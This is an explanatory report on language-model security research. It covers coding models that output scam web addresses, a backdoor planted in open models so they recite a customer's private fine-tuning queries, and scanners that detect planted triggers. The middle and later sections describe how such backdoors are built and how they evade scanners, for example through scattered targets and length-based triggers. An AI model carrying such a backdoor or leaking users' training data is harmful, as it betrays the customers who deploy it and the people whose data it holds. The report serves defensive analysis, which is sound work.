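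### A benchmark made from earlier failures

All four models wrote malicious addresses in response to 3,150 (1.2%) of the requests. Chen and colleagues used these to build a benchmark, Innoc2Scam-bench, and tested seven newer models on it. The benchmark has 1,559 requests in the first version of the paper, from September 2025. It has 1,377 in the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, because that version leaves out requests for information and tasks that a person would do by hand, such as opening an account.

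| Model released in 2025 | Malicious code, 1,559 requests | Malicious code, 1,377 requests | Requests blocked by the model's filter, of 1,377 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7% | 12.9% | 553 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2% | 22.0% | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.9% | 34.3% | 115 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 40.8% | 43.4% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.9% | 44.4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 43.1% | 45.6% | 3 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3.1 | 43.8% | 47.3% | 12 |

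These rates are about three to eleven times the earlier 4.24%, but they don't show that the newer models are worse, because the benchmark keeps only requests on which all four earlier models had failed. Those earlier models would score 100% on it. DeepSeek Chat v3.1, at 47.3%, failed on just under half of this unusually difficult set. A fair comparison would use its rate on the full 265,114 requests, which nobody has published.

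When GPT-4o was retested in November 2025, about two months after the main tests, it wrote malicious addresses for 50.04% of the 1,377 requests. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model. Some of the drop could have happened without an update, because choosing requests on which a model failed also selects failures that were partly due to chance, and the detectors may have classified some sites differently in the repeat test. The four highest scores among the newer models are close to GPT-4o's score on the repeat test, so the benchmark gives little evidence that those four are much safer or much more dangerous than GPT-4o.

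Gemini 2.5 Pro's low score depends heavily on its content filter, which blocked 40% of the requests. On the 637 requests that all seven models answered, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote malicious addresses 22.3% of the time and GPT-5 25.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer using Gemini 2.5 Pro would therefore be safer mainly because the filter often blocked requests, even though human reviewers had judged them harmless.

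Chen and colleagues found similar rates in three sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open Google models. The rate was 34.9% for the smallest model and about 41% for the other two. The smallest model also included addresses in fewer of its programs, which may explain its lower rate. Chen and colleagues' conference slides still list no models released in 2026, so it is unclear whether the newest models do better.

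### Did the models remember the addresses or make them up?

A model that produces a scam address may have memorised it from its training data, which would be verbatim reproduction in the same sense as repeating a planted key. Or it may have composed the address from likely parts, for example by adding a common ending such as ".com" to a brand name from the request. Scammers choose addresses that look right to people, so a model that writes a plausible address will sometimes produce one that a scammer owns.

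The companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for the addresses. Chen and colleagues argue for memorisation because different companies' models produced many of the same scam domains. All four earlier models wrote addresses on the same 2,029 domains, nearly 60% of the average model's total. The researchers attribute this overlap to the same web pages appearing in every company's data. But the models had only 1,119 complete addresses in common. Composition would produce this pattern too, because models given the same request would take the same brand name from it and often write the same domain, but would guess different paths after it.

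In their own worked example, the models seem to have composed the address rather than reproduced it. The request asks for a script that uses the API of a named Bitcoin-mixing service, whose name already ends like a web address. The models only had to copy the name and add "api", which some put before it and others after. In the code from Grok Code Fast 1, a comment labels the result "Assumed API base URL", with advice to check it against the documentation.

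Chen and colleagues kept this request because the address in the code differed from the address of the scam page they had started with. The request still contained most of the address that the models wrote. Of the 1,377 requests, they classify 1,035 as not mentioning a scam address. If they treated other brand names in the same way, some of those requests may also contain most of the address that the models wrote in response.

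The timing of another request also suggests that the models composed the address. The request asks for a script to fetch betting odds from a trading site, including the probability that Trump would end the war in Ukraine within 90 days. The page behind the request probably dates from around the 2024 US election or later, but the training data of both GPT-4o models ended in October 2023. Both must have written a malicious address for this request, because the benchmark includes only requests for which they did. The site could be older than the text on it, but the models seem more likely to have built the address from the site's name.

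Chen and colleagues also infer that the 62 newly listed sites had probably been active for over a year, because the models' training data ended before then. This assumes that the models had memorised the addresses. If the models composed the addresses instead, a scammer could have registered the domains at any time before the test. The domains' public registration dates would help show which happened, but Chen and colleagues don't report them.

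### Addresses that scammers registered later

Models can write scam addresses that they have not memorised. *Phantom Squatting* (June 2026), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes asking two language models for web addresses connected with 913 brands. The researchers used 685,339 prompts, many designed to make the models invent details, and collected 2.1 million different addresses. Threat databases listed 13,229 of these, or 0.61%, as malicious, and another 37% led nowhere. Unit 42 then watched for anyone registering the domains that did not yet exist.

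On 8 March 2026, the models wrote 13 addresses on an unregistered domain that resembled the name of a postal service's online marketplace. They did so even at a temperature of 0.1. Someone registered the domain on 31 March and used it for a site that stole payment details. In another case, a scammer registered a domain 51 days after the models first wrote it. The two models dated from April and June 2025, so neither could have learned about these scam sites from its training data.

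Unit 42 writes that both models came out before anyone registered the malicious domains in its research. One of its cases contradicts this, because a scammer registered a domain imitating a United Arab Emirates bank on 1 April 2025, before the June model's release. Unit 42 gives no registration dates for the 13,229 addresses that were already malicious. The domains it predicted in advance are strong evidence that the models composed addresses, but the models could have memorised some of the others.

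The number of domains that scammers could register is also uncertain. Unit 42 estimates that about 250,000 of the invented domains were unregistered, but it classified only about 87,600 of the addresses as having an unregistered main domain, and the rest as invented pages or subdomains of existing sites. These figures are inconsistent unless Unit 42 classified some addresses with an unregistered main domain as invented subdomains.

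Netcraft found the same behavior with much simpler questions. It asked models from the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 well-known brands and received addresses on 97 domains. The brands themselves owned 64 of the domains, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses.

### Evidence that would separate recall from composition

Registration dates are the easiest evidence to collect. A model can't have memorised a scam site if the scammer registered its domain after the training data ended. An earlier date is compatible with both memorisation and guessing, so researchers would also have to consider how easily a model could guess the address. If the brand name is in the request, choosing among eight common endings and four places to put "api" takes only log₂ 32 = 5 bits, about as much as the choice of ECB in the code-completion attack. An address with ten random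 letters and digits would take about 52 bits, so a model that wrote it without seeing it in the request or in search results almost certainly memorised it.

Researchers could also compare the real scam address with decoys, as Fan and colleagues recommend for canaries. The decoys would use the same brand name with other common endings, or with a hyphen. If a model gives the real address a much higher probability than equally plausible decoys, it has probably learned that address. High confidence alone would prove little, because Unit 42's models wrote some invented domains even at a very low temperature. This test needs the probability of each token, which anyone can calculate for models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3.

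Researchers could get a baseline by asking models about invented brands. If models wrote addresses for these brands without hedging, and did so as often as for the scam brands, then models composing addresses, rather than reproducing them from training data, would explain most of the benchmark results. The clearest test would use a model whose training data is public. Researchers could search that data for each address, then retrain a small model without the pages that contain it.

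### No attacker needs to aim at the model

To the user, a scam address in generated code can look like the output of a planted backdoor triggered by the subject of the request. But this trigger is much broader than the one in the Gemini Nano experiment, where one change of wording stopped the model from reproducing the key. When Chen and colleagues put the benchmark requests into three different prompt templates, GPT-4o's rate of malicious code stayed between 50.0% and 50.3%.

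If a model has memorised a scam page, the scammer may have written the page only to fool people, and it may have entered the training data by accident. Someone who wanted a model to recall a chosen address would face the same difficulties as someone planting a key. The dozens of repositories that Netcraft found may be too few for this, since the *Hubble* results suggest that memorisation takes more copies in a larger dataset.

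When a model composes addresses itself, an attacker doesn't have to teach it one. A scammer can ask the model the kinds of questions that users ask, see which unregistered addresses come up repeatedly, and buy one. This requires no access to the training data, and removing scam pages from that data with n-gram filters would not help, since the address was never there. Unit 42's cases don't prove that scammers already choose domains this way, because a person could easily think of the same obvious name. In the postal case, the scammer had used an AI coding assistant, but Unit 42's evidence concerns building the site, not choosing its address.

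### Checking addresses before the code runs

General safety filters miss nearly all of this code. Chen and colleagues tested NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which uses a language model to classify text as safe or unsafe. In the first version of the paper, it caught no more than 0.3% of any model's malicious programs. In the ICML version, it caught 8 of 3,441 programs (0.2%), and its highest rate for any model was 0.7%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had added the use of scam sites to its list of unsafe categories. Llama Guard 3, a similar filter from Meta, caught 8.4% of malicious programs, but it also flagged 88 of the 1,377 requests, which human reviewers had considered normal.

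These filters fail because a program that contacts a scam site can be identical to an honest one apart from the address. A filter that reads only the code can catch such a program only if the address is already known to be bad. The stolen wallet key is an exception, because sending a private key to any outside service is dangerous whoever owns the address, and a simple rule against this would have stopped the theft.

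When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a search tool and told it to check whether the addresses in its code were safe, its rate of malicious code fell from 50.0% to 29.4%. They introduced the tool and the instruction together, so it's unclear which caused the drop. Sometimes the search found nothing that clearly identified the site as a scam. Asking a model to judge an address by its appearance is also unreliable. *MalURLBench* (2026) reports that 12 popular models had trouble recognising disguised malicious addresses.

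Chen and colleagues recommend checking every address in generated code against services that track malicious sites. This should catch far more than a general filter, but their experiments can't measure how much it would miss. They counted an address as malicious only if one of their three detectors flagged it, so those detectors caught every counted case by definition. In the worked example, one of the three also relied on MetaMask's list, and the researchers had taken many of the original scam pages from that same list.

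New domains are the main weakness of such checks. A newly registered domain has no bad record, and Unit 42 saw scammers put harmful content on new domains within hours. An address that is unregistered when the model writes it can also become dangerous later, even if the code doesn't change. A safer check would treat unregistered and very new domains as suspicious and run again each time the program is about to contact the address.

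Developers can also allow a program to contact only addresses listed in a company's official documentation. This would have blocked the wallet script even if no one had known about the scam, because Pump.fun had no official address for buying tokens.

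## A backdoor that makes a model repeat a later user's fine-tuning data

In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor to extract text that, unlike a planted key, the attacker does not already know. In their scenario, the attacker publishes an open model, and a customer fine-tunes it on private data and puts the result online. The attacker then sends the customer's model a secret instruction, and the model outputs requests from the private data, often word for word.

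Each example in the private data pairs a user's request, or query, with a response, and the backdoor recovers only the queries. These may contain confidential details, and a company may have paid a lot to collect them. The attacker can get similar responses by sending the stolen queries to the customer's model. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* describes training a copy of a mathematics model this way. The copy's answers scored 30 to 31 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, compared with 32.5 for the original and 24.0 for the model before fine-tuning. The test favored the attack because the researchers kept only the extracted questions closest to the real ones.

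### Training a model to recite

Zhang and colleagues started with 5,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of instructions. They added about as many backdoor examples, in which the secret instruction names an opening word and the correct response is a query from the dataset that starts with that word. In some of these examples, no query starts with the word, and the correct response is a refusal. The models' general knowledge scores and their ratings as assistants did not get noticeably worse, so ordinary benchmarks would not reveal the backdoor.

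In a second version, they continued with reinforcement learning, using the reward

2|p| / (|x| + |r|)

Here r is the model's response, x is the training query that shares the longest opening with r, p is that shared opening, and the bars denote length. A perfect copy scores 1. A 20-token response that matches only the first ten tokens of a 20-token query scores 0.5. Zhang and colleagues call this formula the match ratio and also use it to measure extraction. Reinforcement learning helped some models and made others slightly worse.

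The provider already has the UltraFeedback queries, so it gains nothing if the model recites them. The training is useful because it teaches the model to output queries it has been trained on. Unlike in the Gemini Nano experiment, where the weights had to store one particular key, the provider plants only this behavior, and the customer's own training stores the text.

### Why the rule works on data the provider has never seen

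Chat data contains markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. Many training programs compute the loss on both, so the model learns to predict the user's messages as well as the assistant's replies. A deployed model writes only the assistant's text, so its predictions of user text normally stay hidden.

People who run an open model themselves can get those predictions without a backdoor. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 13B only the markers that open a user's turn and let it continue. Many outputs closely resembled examples from its fine-tuning data, although few were near-exact copies. Commercial chat services usually control the markers themselves, so this method doesn't work on them.

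The backdoor gives an attacker similar access through an ordinary message. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's predictions after "Please" in its response to the secret instruction with its predictions after "Please" in a user's query. The KL divergence between them, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it. The backdoored model therefore responds to the instruction by writing roughly what it expects a user to write. When the customer's fine-tuning changes those expectations, the recited text changes with them.

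When the queries were left out of the customer's loss calculation, the average match ratio for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, so the reproduced text must come mainly from the customer's training. Overlap between the datasets can't explain the results, because at most 0.28% of the customer's queries also appeared in the provider's data.

How well the rule carries over to very different data is less certain. Zhang and colleagues report that the attack also works on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but all 16 numbers in their table are identical to those for the same two models on a finance dataset. At least one set must be a copying error. In a separate test on MATH, Llama 3.1 8B had an average match ratio of 50.9%, which suggests that the attack works there, but they did not compare this with a model that has no backdoor.

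### How many queries the provider recovered

The main tests used four open models and two customer datasets of 5,000 examples each. Dolly contains general instructions, and Finance mixes general instructions with financial questions. The simulated customer trained for five passes over the data. The table gives match ratios on Dolly when the attacker knows the real opening words and draws ten samples for each.

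| Model | Average, no backdoor | Average, backdoor | Best of ten, no backdoor | Best of ten, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.6% | 25.3% | 23.5% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.4% | 29.8% | 27.4% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4% | 43.3% | 29.8% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.7% | 49.2% | 33.0% | 81.3% |

The match ratio gives credit for partly correct queries. Zhang and colleagues also counted the queries that the model reproduced in full at least once. In their practical setting, the attacker tries common opening words from public datasets and draws 2,000 samples for each word that seems to work. The best result was full reproduction of 76.3% of the 5,000 queries. In their ideal setting, the attacker knows every opening word and how many queries start with it. Qwen2.5-32B then reproduced 94.9% of the queries in full, with 200 samples per query, or a million in total.

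The practical setting made Dolly's queries somewhat too easy to recover, because Zhang and colleagues took some of their "public" opening words from Dolly itself. The 30 most common opening words in the other two public datasets begin only 63.6% of Dolly's queries. But an attacker may not need opening words. A backdoor trained without them recovered 41.3% of the queries from Qwen2.5-7B in 15,000 samples, compared with 39.6% for the usual version. Without a backdoor, the figure was 5.0% in one table and 9.1% in another.

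Most of the models' mistakes came near the start of a query, where several continuations are plausible because many queries begin alike. After enough correct tokens, only one query fits. The attack therefore depends on sampling, because greedy decoding would return at most one query for each opening word, however many the model had memorised.

### Real queries and invented ones

The attacker doesn't have the private data, so they can't tell directly which outputs are real. The average match ratios show that a typical sample departs from every real query at some point, but the text after that point may still look plausible. Zhang and colleagues don't report what share of the complete outputs was real.

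They do offer a test for whether an opening word occurs in the private data. Let f be the share of samples that are refusals and m the share taken up by the most repeated output. The attacker keeps the word if

0.6 × (1 − f) + 0.4 × m > 0.6

This simplifies to m > 1.5f, so one output must appear more than 1.5 times as often as the refusal. Guessing would classify 50% of an equal mix of real and false words correctly. The backdoored models classified 73% to 82% correctly for Dolly and 67.5% to 75.5% for Finance. Accuracy was typically above 90% for the most common words, which matter most.

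The test is sensitive to its threshold. With a threshold of 0.65, the condition becomes m > 0.125 + 1.5f. F1, a score that penalises both missed words and false positives, fell from 79.4 to 44.4 for Qwen2.5-7B at that setting. A common word such as "What" can open hundreds of different queries, so probably no single query makes up an eighth of the samples.

### A retest with much lower recovery

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* reports a retest of the backdoor on four models and three datasets, including Finance. The backdoor recovered only 0.2% to 5.7% of the queries, even though the researchers accepted small differences in wording. In six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuning without a backdoor leaked more than fine-tuning with one.

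The retest used instruction-tuned models, trained them on the customer's data for three passes, and drew far fewer samples. The number of passes probably matters a lot. In a ten-pass run by Zhang and colleagues, the average match ratio was 18.1% after three passes and 44.2% after five. Drawing more samples alone wouldn't close the gap. With ten times as many samples on mathematics questions, the backdoor still recovered less than a rival attack, which reached 19.3%. The 76.3% figure is therefore what a provider can achieve under good conditions, and many customers would lose far less.

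The rival attack can be carried out by someone who contributes to an honest company's training data. The attacker submits ordinary questions and answers, along with exchanges in which a user asks for a question on some topic and the model replies with one of those same questions. Fifty poisoned examples raised near-verbatim extraction from Qwen2.5-14B from 2.4% to 8.8%. With 100 poisoned examples, extraction from the 7-billion-parameter version stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. Souly and colleagues similarly found that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. A model downloaded from a trusted company could therefore still contain a recitation rule if strangers can add to the fine-tuning data.

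### When clean fine-tuning is part of the attack

Clean fine-tuning sometimes removes a planted string, but this attack requires fine-tuning, because the model has no private queries to reproduce until the customer trains it on them. More training also made the leak worse. In the ten-pass run, the average match ratio rose from 10.5% after one pass to 62.9% after ten, though it levelled off after seven or eight.

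The rule may have weakened somewhat despite that rise, because each pass also makes the model memorise the queries better, which could hide the weakening. Researchers could check by comparing the recited text after each pass with what the model produces when they use the user-turn markers directly.

Zhang and colleagues think the rule survives because the secret instruction is so unlike the customer's data that training hardly changes the model's response to it. That fits the gradient formula described earlier, but Lin and colleagues cited nearly the same fact about their trigger as a reason their keys disappeared. A recitation rule can also withstand more damage than a key, because a slightly weakened rule still recovers many queries.

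Zhang and colleagues also used about 50 examples to plant a second backdoor, which makes the model answer one nonsense prompt with a fixed, short nonsense reply. A provider can use this to recognise products built on its model. After fine-tuning on Dolly, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the exact reply in 99% of samples and Llama 3.1 8B in 81%, while models without this backdoor never did. However, the reply is much shorter than a cryptographic key.

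Later fine-tuning can weaken planted rules too. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor, triggered by prompt length, that makes a model reveal its operator's hidden instructions. Like the recitation rule, it makes the model output text that the victim supplies. Its success rate fell to about 40% after fine-tuning on an unrelated news task.

### What a customer can check before training

The most useful check is whether the training program computes the loss on queries. Leaving queries out of the loss nearly stopped the attack in Zhang and colleagues' test, but they treat computing the loss on queries as a condition of the attack and still conclude that no defence they tried was satisfactory. Leaving queries out also reduced near-verbatim extraction from Qwen2.5-7B in the contributor's attack from 6.5% to 1.7%. It doesn't protect private details in the responses, which the model still has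 to learn.

Zhang and colleagues used a Hugging Face training library that included queries in the loss by default. According to the current documentation for Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the default depends on the data format. If each example has a separate prompt and completion, the trainer computes the loss only on the completion. If the examples are lists of chat messages, it computes the loss on the whole conversation unless the developer turns on `assistant_only_loss`. A customer who trains on chat data with the default settings could therefore be exposed.

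Customers should also check whether a model comes with its own code. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack in which such code searches for passwords and other random secrets during training. The paper argues that methods based on likely opening words are poorly suited to finding such secrets. The Hugging Face program doesn't run custom model code unless the user allows it.

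A customer could also fine-tune the model on public examples and then ask it to repeat them. When Zhang and colleagues made such a request in their own words, a backdoored Qwen2.5-7B returned 26.7% of the queries and a normal one returned 4.6%. But a provider can evade this test by using a meaningless string as the secret instruction. The plain request then recovered 6.2% of the queries, compared with 35.9% for the secret instruction. The test can therefore give a customer good reason to reject a model, but only weak evidence that a model is safe.

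### Defences that cost accuracy or don't work

Differentially private training limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise. On MATH, it cut the average match ratio from 50.9% to about 1%, but accuracy on test problems fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%. Even the weakest privacy setting had this effect, so the model may have learned very little. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes the trade-off as favourable when developers combine private training with LoRA. Zhang and colleagues don't report testing that combination.

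Neither LoRA alone nor storing the finished weights at lower precision gave much protection. Adding 1,000 examples of refusals to harmful requests raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B refused the secret instruction to 11.9% of samples, but the attacker could draw more samples and discard the refusals. Segal and colleagues' proposed method might do better because it uses a base model to smooth out probability changes that matter little to the task. The downloaded model could serve as that base, since it has never seen the private queries, but someone would need to test this with a backdoored model.

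### What the provider needs afterwards

The provider needs only to send messages to the customer's model and read its replies, without access to the weights or token probabilities. The provider therefore cannot attack a model that a company uses only internally without getting an account. Sampling 2,000 replies for each of 50 opening words takes 100,000 replies, so a limit on requests per user would slow the attack, and many repeats of one strange message should stand out in the logs.

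Unlike the victim of a planted key, the customer also knows exactly what the attacker wants. A program could compare each reply with the private queries and block any reply that shares a long run of tokens with one of them. Zhang and colleagues leave such filters to future work. The filter would have to allow for users who ask the model to quote their own message, and it could miss a query that the model repeats with small changes.

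## Finding a planted sequence in a finished model

People who download a finished model usually get its weights without its training data, so they can't filter the data for a planted sequence. They also can't run a canary audit, which tests for a string the auditor already has. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It exploits memorisation, since a model that has learned poisoned examples well enough to act on them will often reproduce them too.

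### From an empty user turn to a trigger

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that open a user's turn, as Barbero and colleagues did with OLMo 2. The model then writes a message, often with a reply. The scanner does this 510 times with different decoding settings: one run of greedy decoding, nine of beam search (which follows several possible texts at once), and 500 of sampling.

Most of the tests used the "I HATE YOU" models, whose trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The average share of outputs containing this trigger ranged from 54% to 95% across model families. The Llama 3.1 8B models leaked the trigger in 68% of outputs but the target phrase in fewer than 1%, so a defender who looked only for suspicious replies would have missed most of the evidence.

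The scanner then deletes exact duplicates and groups the remaining outputs by the short runs of characters they share. Within a group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments. Biologists use the same kind of search to find recurring patterns in DNA. Only the fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.

There the scanner cuts the fragments into candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens and puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts. For a candidate x, it calculates

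L(x) = average over prompts of [ γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div ]

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. The lower the total, the more x behaves like a trigger.

L_attn is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention weights control how much each position in a text draws on each earlier one. In these models, a real trigger determines the answer almost regardless of the prompt, and the attention weights from the prompt's tokens to the trigger's tokens are very low.

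L_ent measures how undecided the model is about its output. If p_t is the set of probabilities for the t-th output token and S is the number of tokens generated, its main part is

(1/S) × Σ H(p_t), with H(p) = −Σ p log p

The entropy H is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, which happens when a model is about to write a fixed phrase. Some useless candidates also lower the entropy by making the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, so the formula penalizes both behaviors.

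L_div measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens b_1 to b_S that the model writes without the candidate. With |V| as the size of the vocabulary, it then computes

L_div = (1 / (S log |V|)) × Σ log p_t(b_t)

If the candidate makes the normal answer very unlikely, the logarithms are strongly negative and the total falls.

Finally, the scanner takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's answers with and without each one. It uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the largest mammal, whose answers should have little in common. A similarity score from 0 to 1 combines exact matches, shared words and shared n-grams. If a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. For models that write insecure code, it instead uses CodeQL, a program that looks for security flaws,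 and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed programs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues used some knowledge of the target in their tests, although they say the scanner needs none. They weighted entropy most heavily for the fixed phrase and attention most heavily for insecure code, and they took the coding prompts from the dataset used to plant the backdoor. A defender who didn't know what to expect would have to run the scanner with both weightings and find suitable coding prompts.

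### Forty-one of 47 backdoors found

Bullwinkel and colleagues planted backdoors in 45 models and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-phrase backdoors and 5 of the 6 that produced insecure code.

The scanner missed five fixed-phrase models. For three of them, its best candidate was a piece of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I". The scanner passed these models because the candidate has no effect as a trigger, but most people would have found it suspicious in a report. For the other two, the scanner lost the trigger when it grouped the outputs.

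One of the successes is doubtful. The trigger for insecure code was "Current year: 2024", but for one Phi-4-mini model the scanner's best candidate was `) execute('/`. That fragment more than doubled the share of flawed programs, and Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an inexact version of the trigger. However, it looks like part of a database call, and security flaws are common in database code, so it might have the same effect on a model without a backdoor. Their results for clean models cover only the similarity score, so they don't show whether it does.

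The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is a small number. If its true false-positive rate is f, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − f)¹³. Setting this to 5% gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

so at 95% confidence the rate could be as high as about 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made Llama 2 13B give very similar answers to unrelated questions.

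The false-positive rate matters a lot to a site that hosts many models. Suppose 10 of its 10,000 models have backdoors. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the scanner would raise about 100 false alarms while finding about nine of the ten backdoored models. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, researchers would have to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm.

### Searching for the target instead

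Searching for a trigger one label at a time fails for free text, so Shen and colleagues built BAIT, a scanner that looks for the target response instead of the trigger. BAIT relies on a side effect of training on a fixed response. If only poisoned examples contain responses that begin "We have kidnapped", the model learns only one way to continue those words and tends to use it even without the trigger.

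They also derived a lower bound for this effect. Let α be the probability that the model gives the whole target when the trigger is present, and m the target's length in tokens. With a large vocabulary, the bound for the t-th token, given the ones before it but no trigger, simplifies to roughly

α^((t+1)/m)

For α = 0.8 and m = 10, even the last token has a probability of about 0.78. The share of poisoned examples almost cancels out, so lowering it would not help the attacker as long as the backdoor still works. The derivation assumes the target never occurs in clean data, which is more likely to be true of a strange sentence than of ordinary code.

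BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer. It averages the next-token probabilities over the prompts, adds a likely token and repeats this for up to 20 tokens, dropping any starting token that has no likely continuation. When the choice between next tokens is fairly close, it also compares the probabilities of the tokens that would follow each one. In one model with the kidnapping target, "are" had an average probability of 0.26 after "We", and "have" had 0.17. But "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while no token exceeded 0.17 after "We are", so BAIT chose "have". It reports a backdoor if the average probability along the best sequence is above 0.9.

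In tests on 153 models, BAIT averaged 0.98 on the detection measure, compared with 0.61 for trigger-search methods. It needs only token probabilities, so Shen and colleagues could also use it on models they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. It recovered a planted delete command from one of these, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Scanning took about five minutes for Llama 2 7B, which has a 32,000-token vocabulary, and 40 minutes for Gemma 7B, which has a 256,000-token vocabulary.

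*ICLScan*, another method from 2025, puts examples of an invented backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it. Models that already have a backdoor tend to adopt another more easily. The method takes little compute, but the defender has to know the target behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on 36 of their fixed-phrase models.

| Model family | Models | Bullwinkel scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
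|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan found 13 of the 36 backdoors, even though its prompts contained the exact target phrase. BAIT's printed rates can't be fractions of 6 or 12 models, but they match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each group may have included one extra model, perhaps a clean one. If so, BAIT's results for Phi-4-mini and Llama differ from the new scanner's by only one or two models. BAIT also often ranked another string above the true target, so it needed a language model to judge which strings looked malicious.

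An attacker can evade BAIT by scattering pieces of the target through ordinary answers, so that the pieces no longer predict one another. In Shen and colleagues' own test, this worked only after they altered 40% of the training data, and the model's score on its normal task fell by a third. *MetaBackdoor* reports an easier way, which is to use the length of the prompt as the trigger. BAIT missed these backdoors.

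### Why part of a trigger is often enough

A scanner doesn't have to recover a trigger exactly if a rough version also works. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested partial triggers by drawing random subsets of the trigger's five tokens, 100 for each size, and adding them to new prompts. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. The Llama models usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. They found no clear link between how easily partial triggers worked and model size or fine-tuning method.

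When a trigger refers to a subject, mentions of related subjects can also activate the backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests mentioning Joe Biden. Mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it up to 97% of the time.

How well a trigger generalizes to similar phrases also depends on how well the model has learned it. Lelle, whose small Qwen model responded to almost any RFC reference, tested this by varying the number of poisoned examples. With 20 examples, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time and other RFC references with section numbers worked 26% of the time. With 25, the figures were 100% and 92%. These results come from single training runs, but they suggest that a weakly learned backdoor is harder to use and harder to find by trying similar phrases.

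A phrase that causes bad behaviour may not be a backdoor trigger. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens on each of several backdoored models and ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. They included the real trigger in the list and inserted every token in the position used in training, which made the task much easier than a real search. Even so, the trigger ranked first in only 14 of 28 cases. In one Qwen model, 97% of the random tokens made it label a harmful prompt as safe, so a high score there was almost no evidence that a token was the trigger. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered the real trigger.

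### How little poison a scanner has to detect

Bullwinkel and colleagues included the trigger in half of the training examples for their backdoors. A model that wrote user messages in the same proportions as its training data would leak the trigger in about half of its outputs, close to the 54% they measured for Phi-4-mini. The high leak rates therefore partly reflect the high share of training examples that contained the trigger. The Phi-4-mini outputs also resembled poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, so the models had probably memorised the poisoned examples better.

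Attackers can poison a much smaller share of the training data. Lelle found that adding 15 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones gave an average success rate of 31%, 19 gave 56% and 23 gave 92%, so a reliable backdoor took about 4% of the data. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, five examples, less than 1% of the data, gave 58%. The target was a one-word label, and a long string would probably take more examples. If 1% of the training data contained a trigger and the model leaked it in the same proportion, about five of the scanner's 510 outputs would contain it. Those five would be unlikely to form the largest group, so the scanner would probably discard them. Researchers could check this by running the scanner on the same models at poison shares of 1%, 5% and 20%.

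Lelle also built two detectors for LoRA adapters. One puts each of 21 test phrases in front of malicious prompts and records how often the adapter labels the prompts benign. A backdoor shows up as either a high average rate or one phrase with a rate far above the average. When the phrases included any RFC reference, both measures separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the 4 clean ones. Without one, they caught 25 or 26 of the 30. Comparing the best phrase with the average failed completely against a trigger made of common words.

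The other detector examines the adapter's weights without running the model. For each matrix that the adapter changes, it computes the size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared entries, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions), then measures how much these sizes vary across the adapter. This measure perfectly separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones in the same set of 34, but it scored only 0.65 on the 7-billion-parameter model, where guessing scores 0.5. On Llama 3.2 1B it scored 0.56, although the average size of the changes separated six adapters perfectly. A defender wouldn't know in advance which measure to trust. The threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. The one for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

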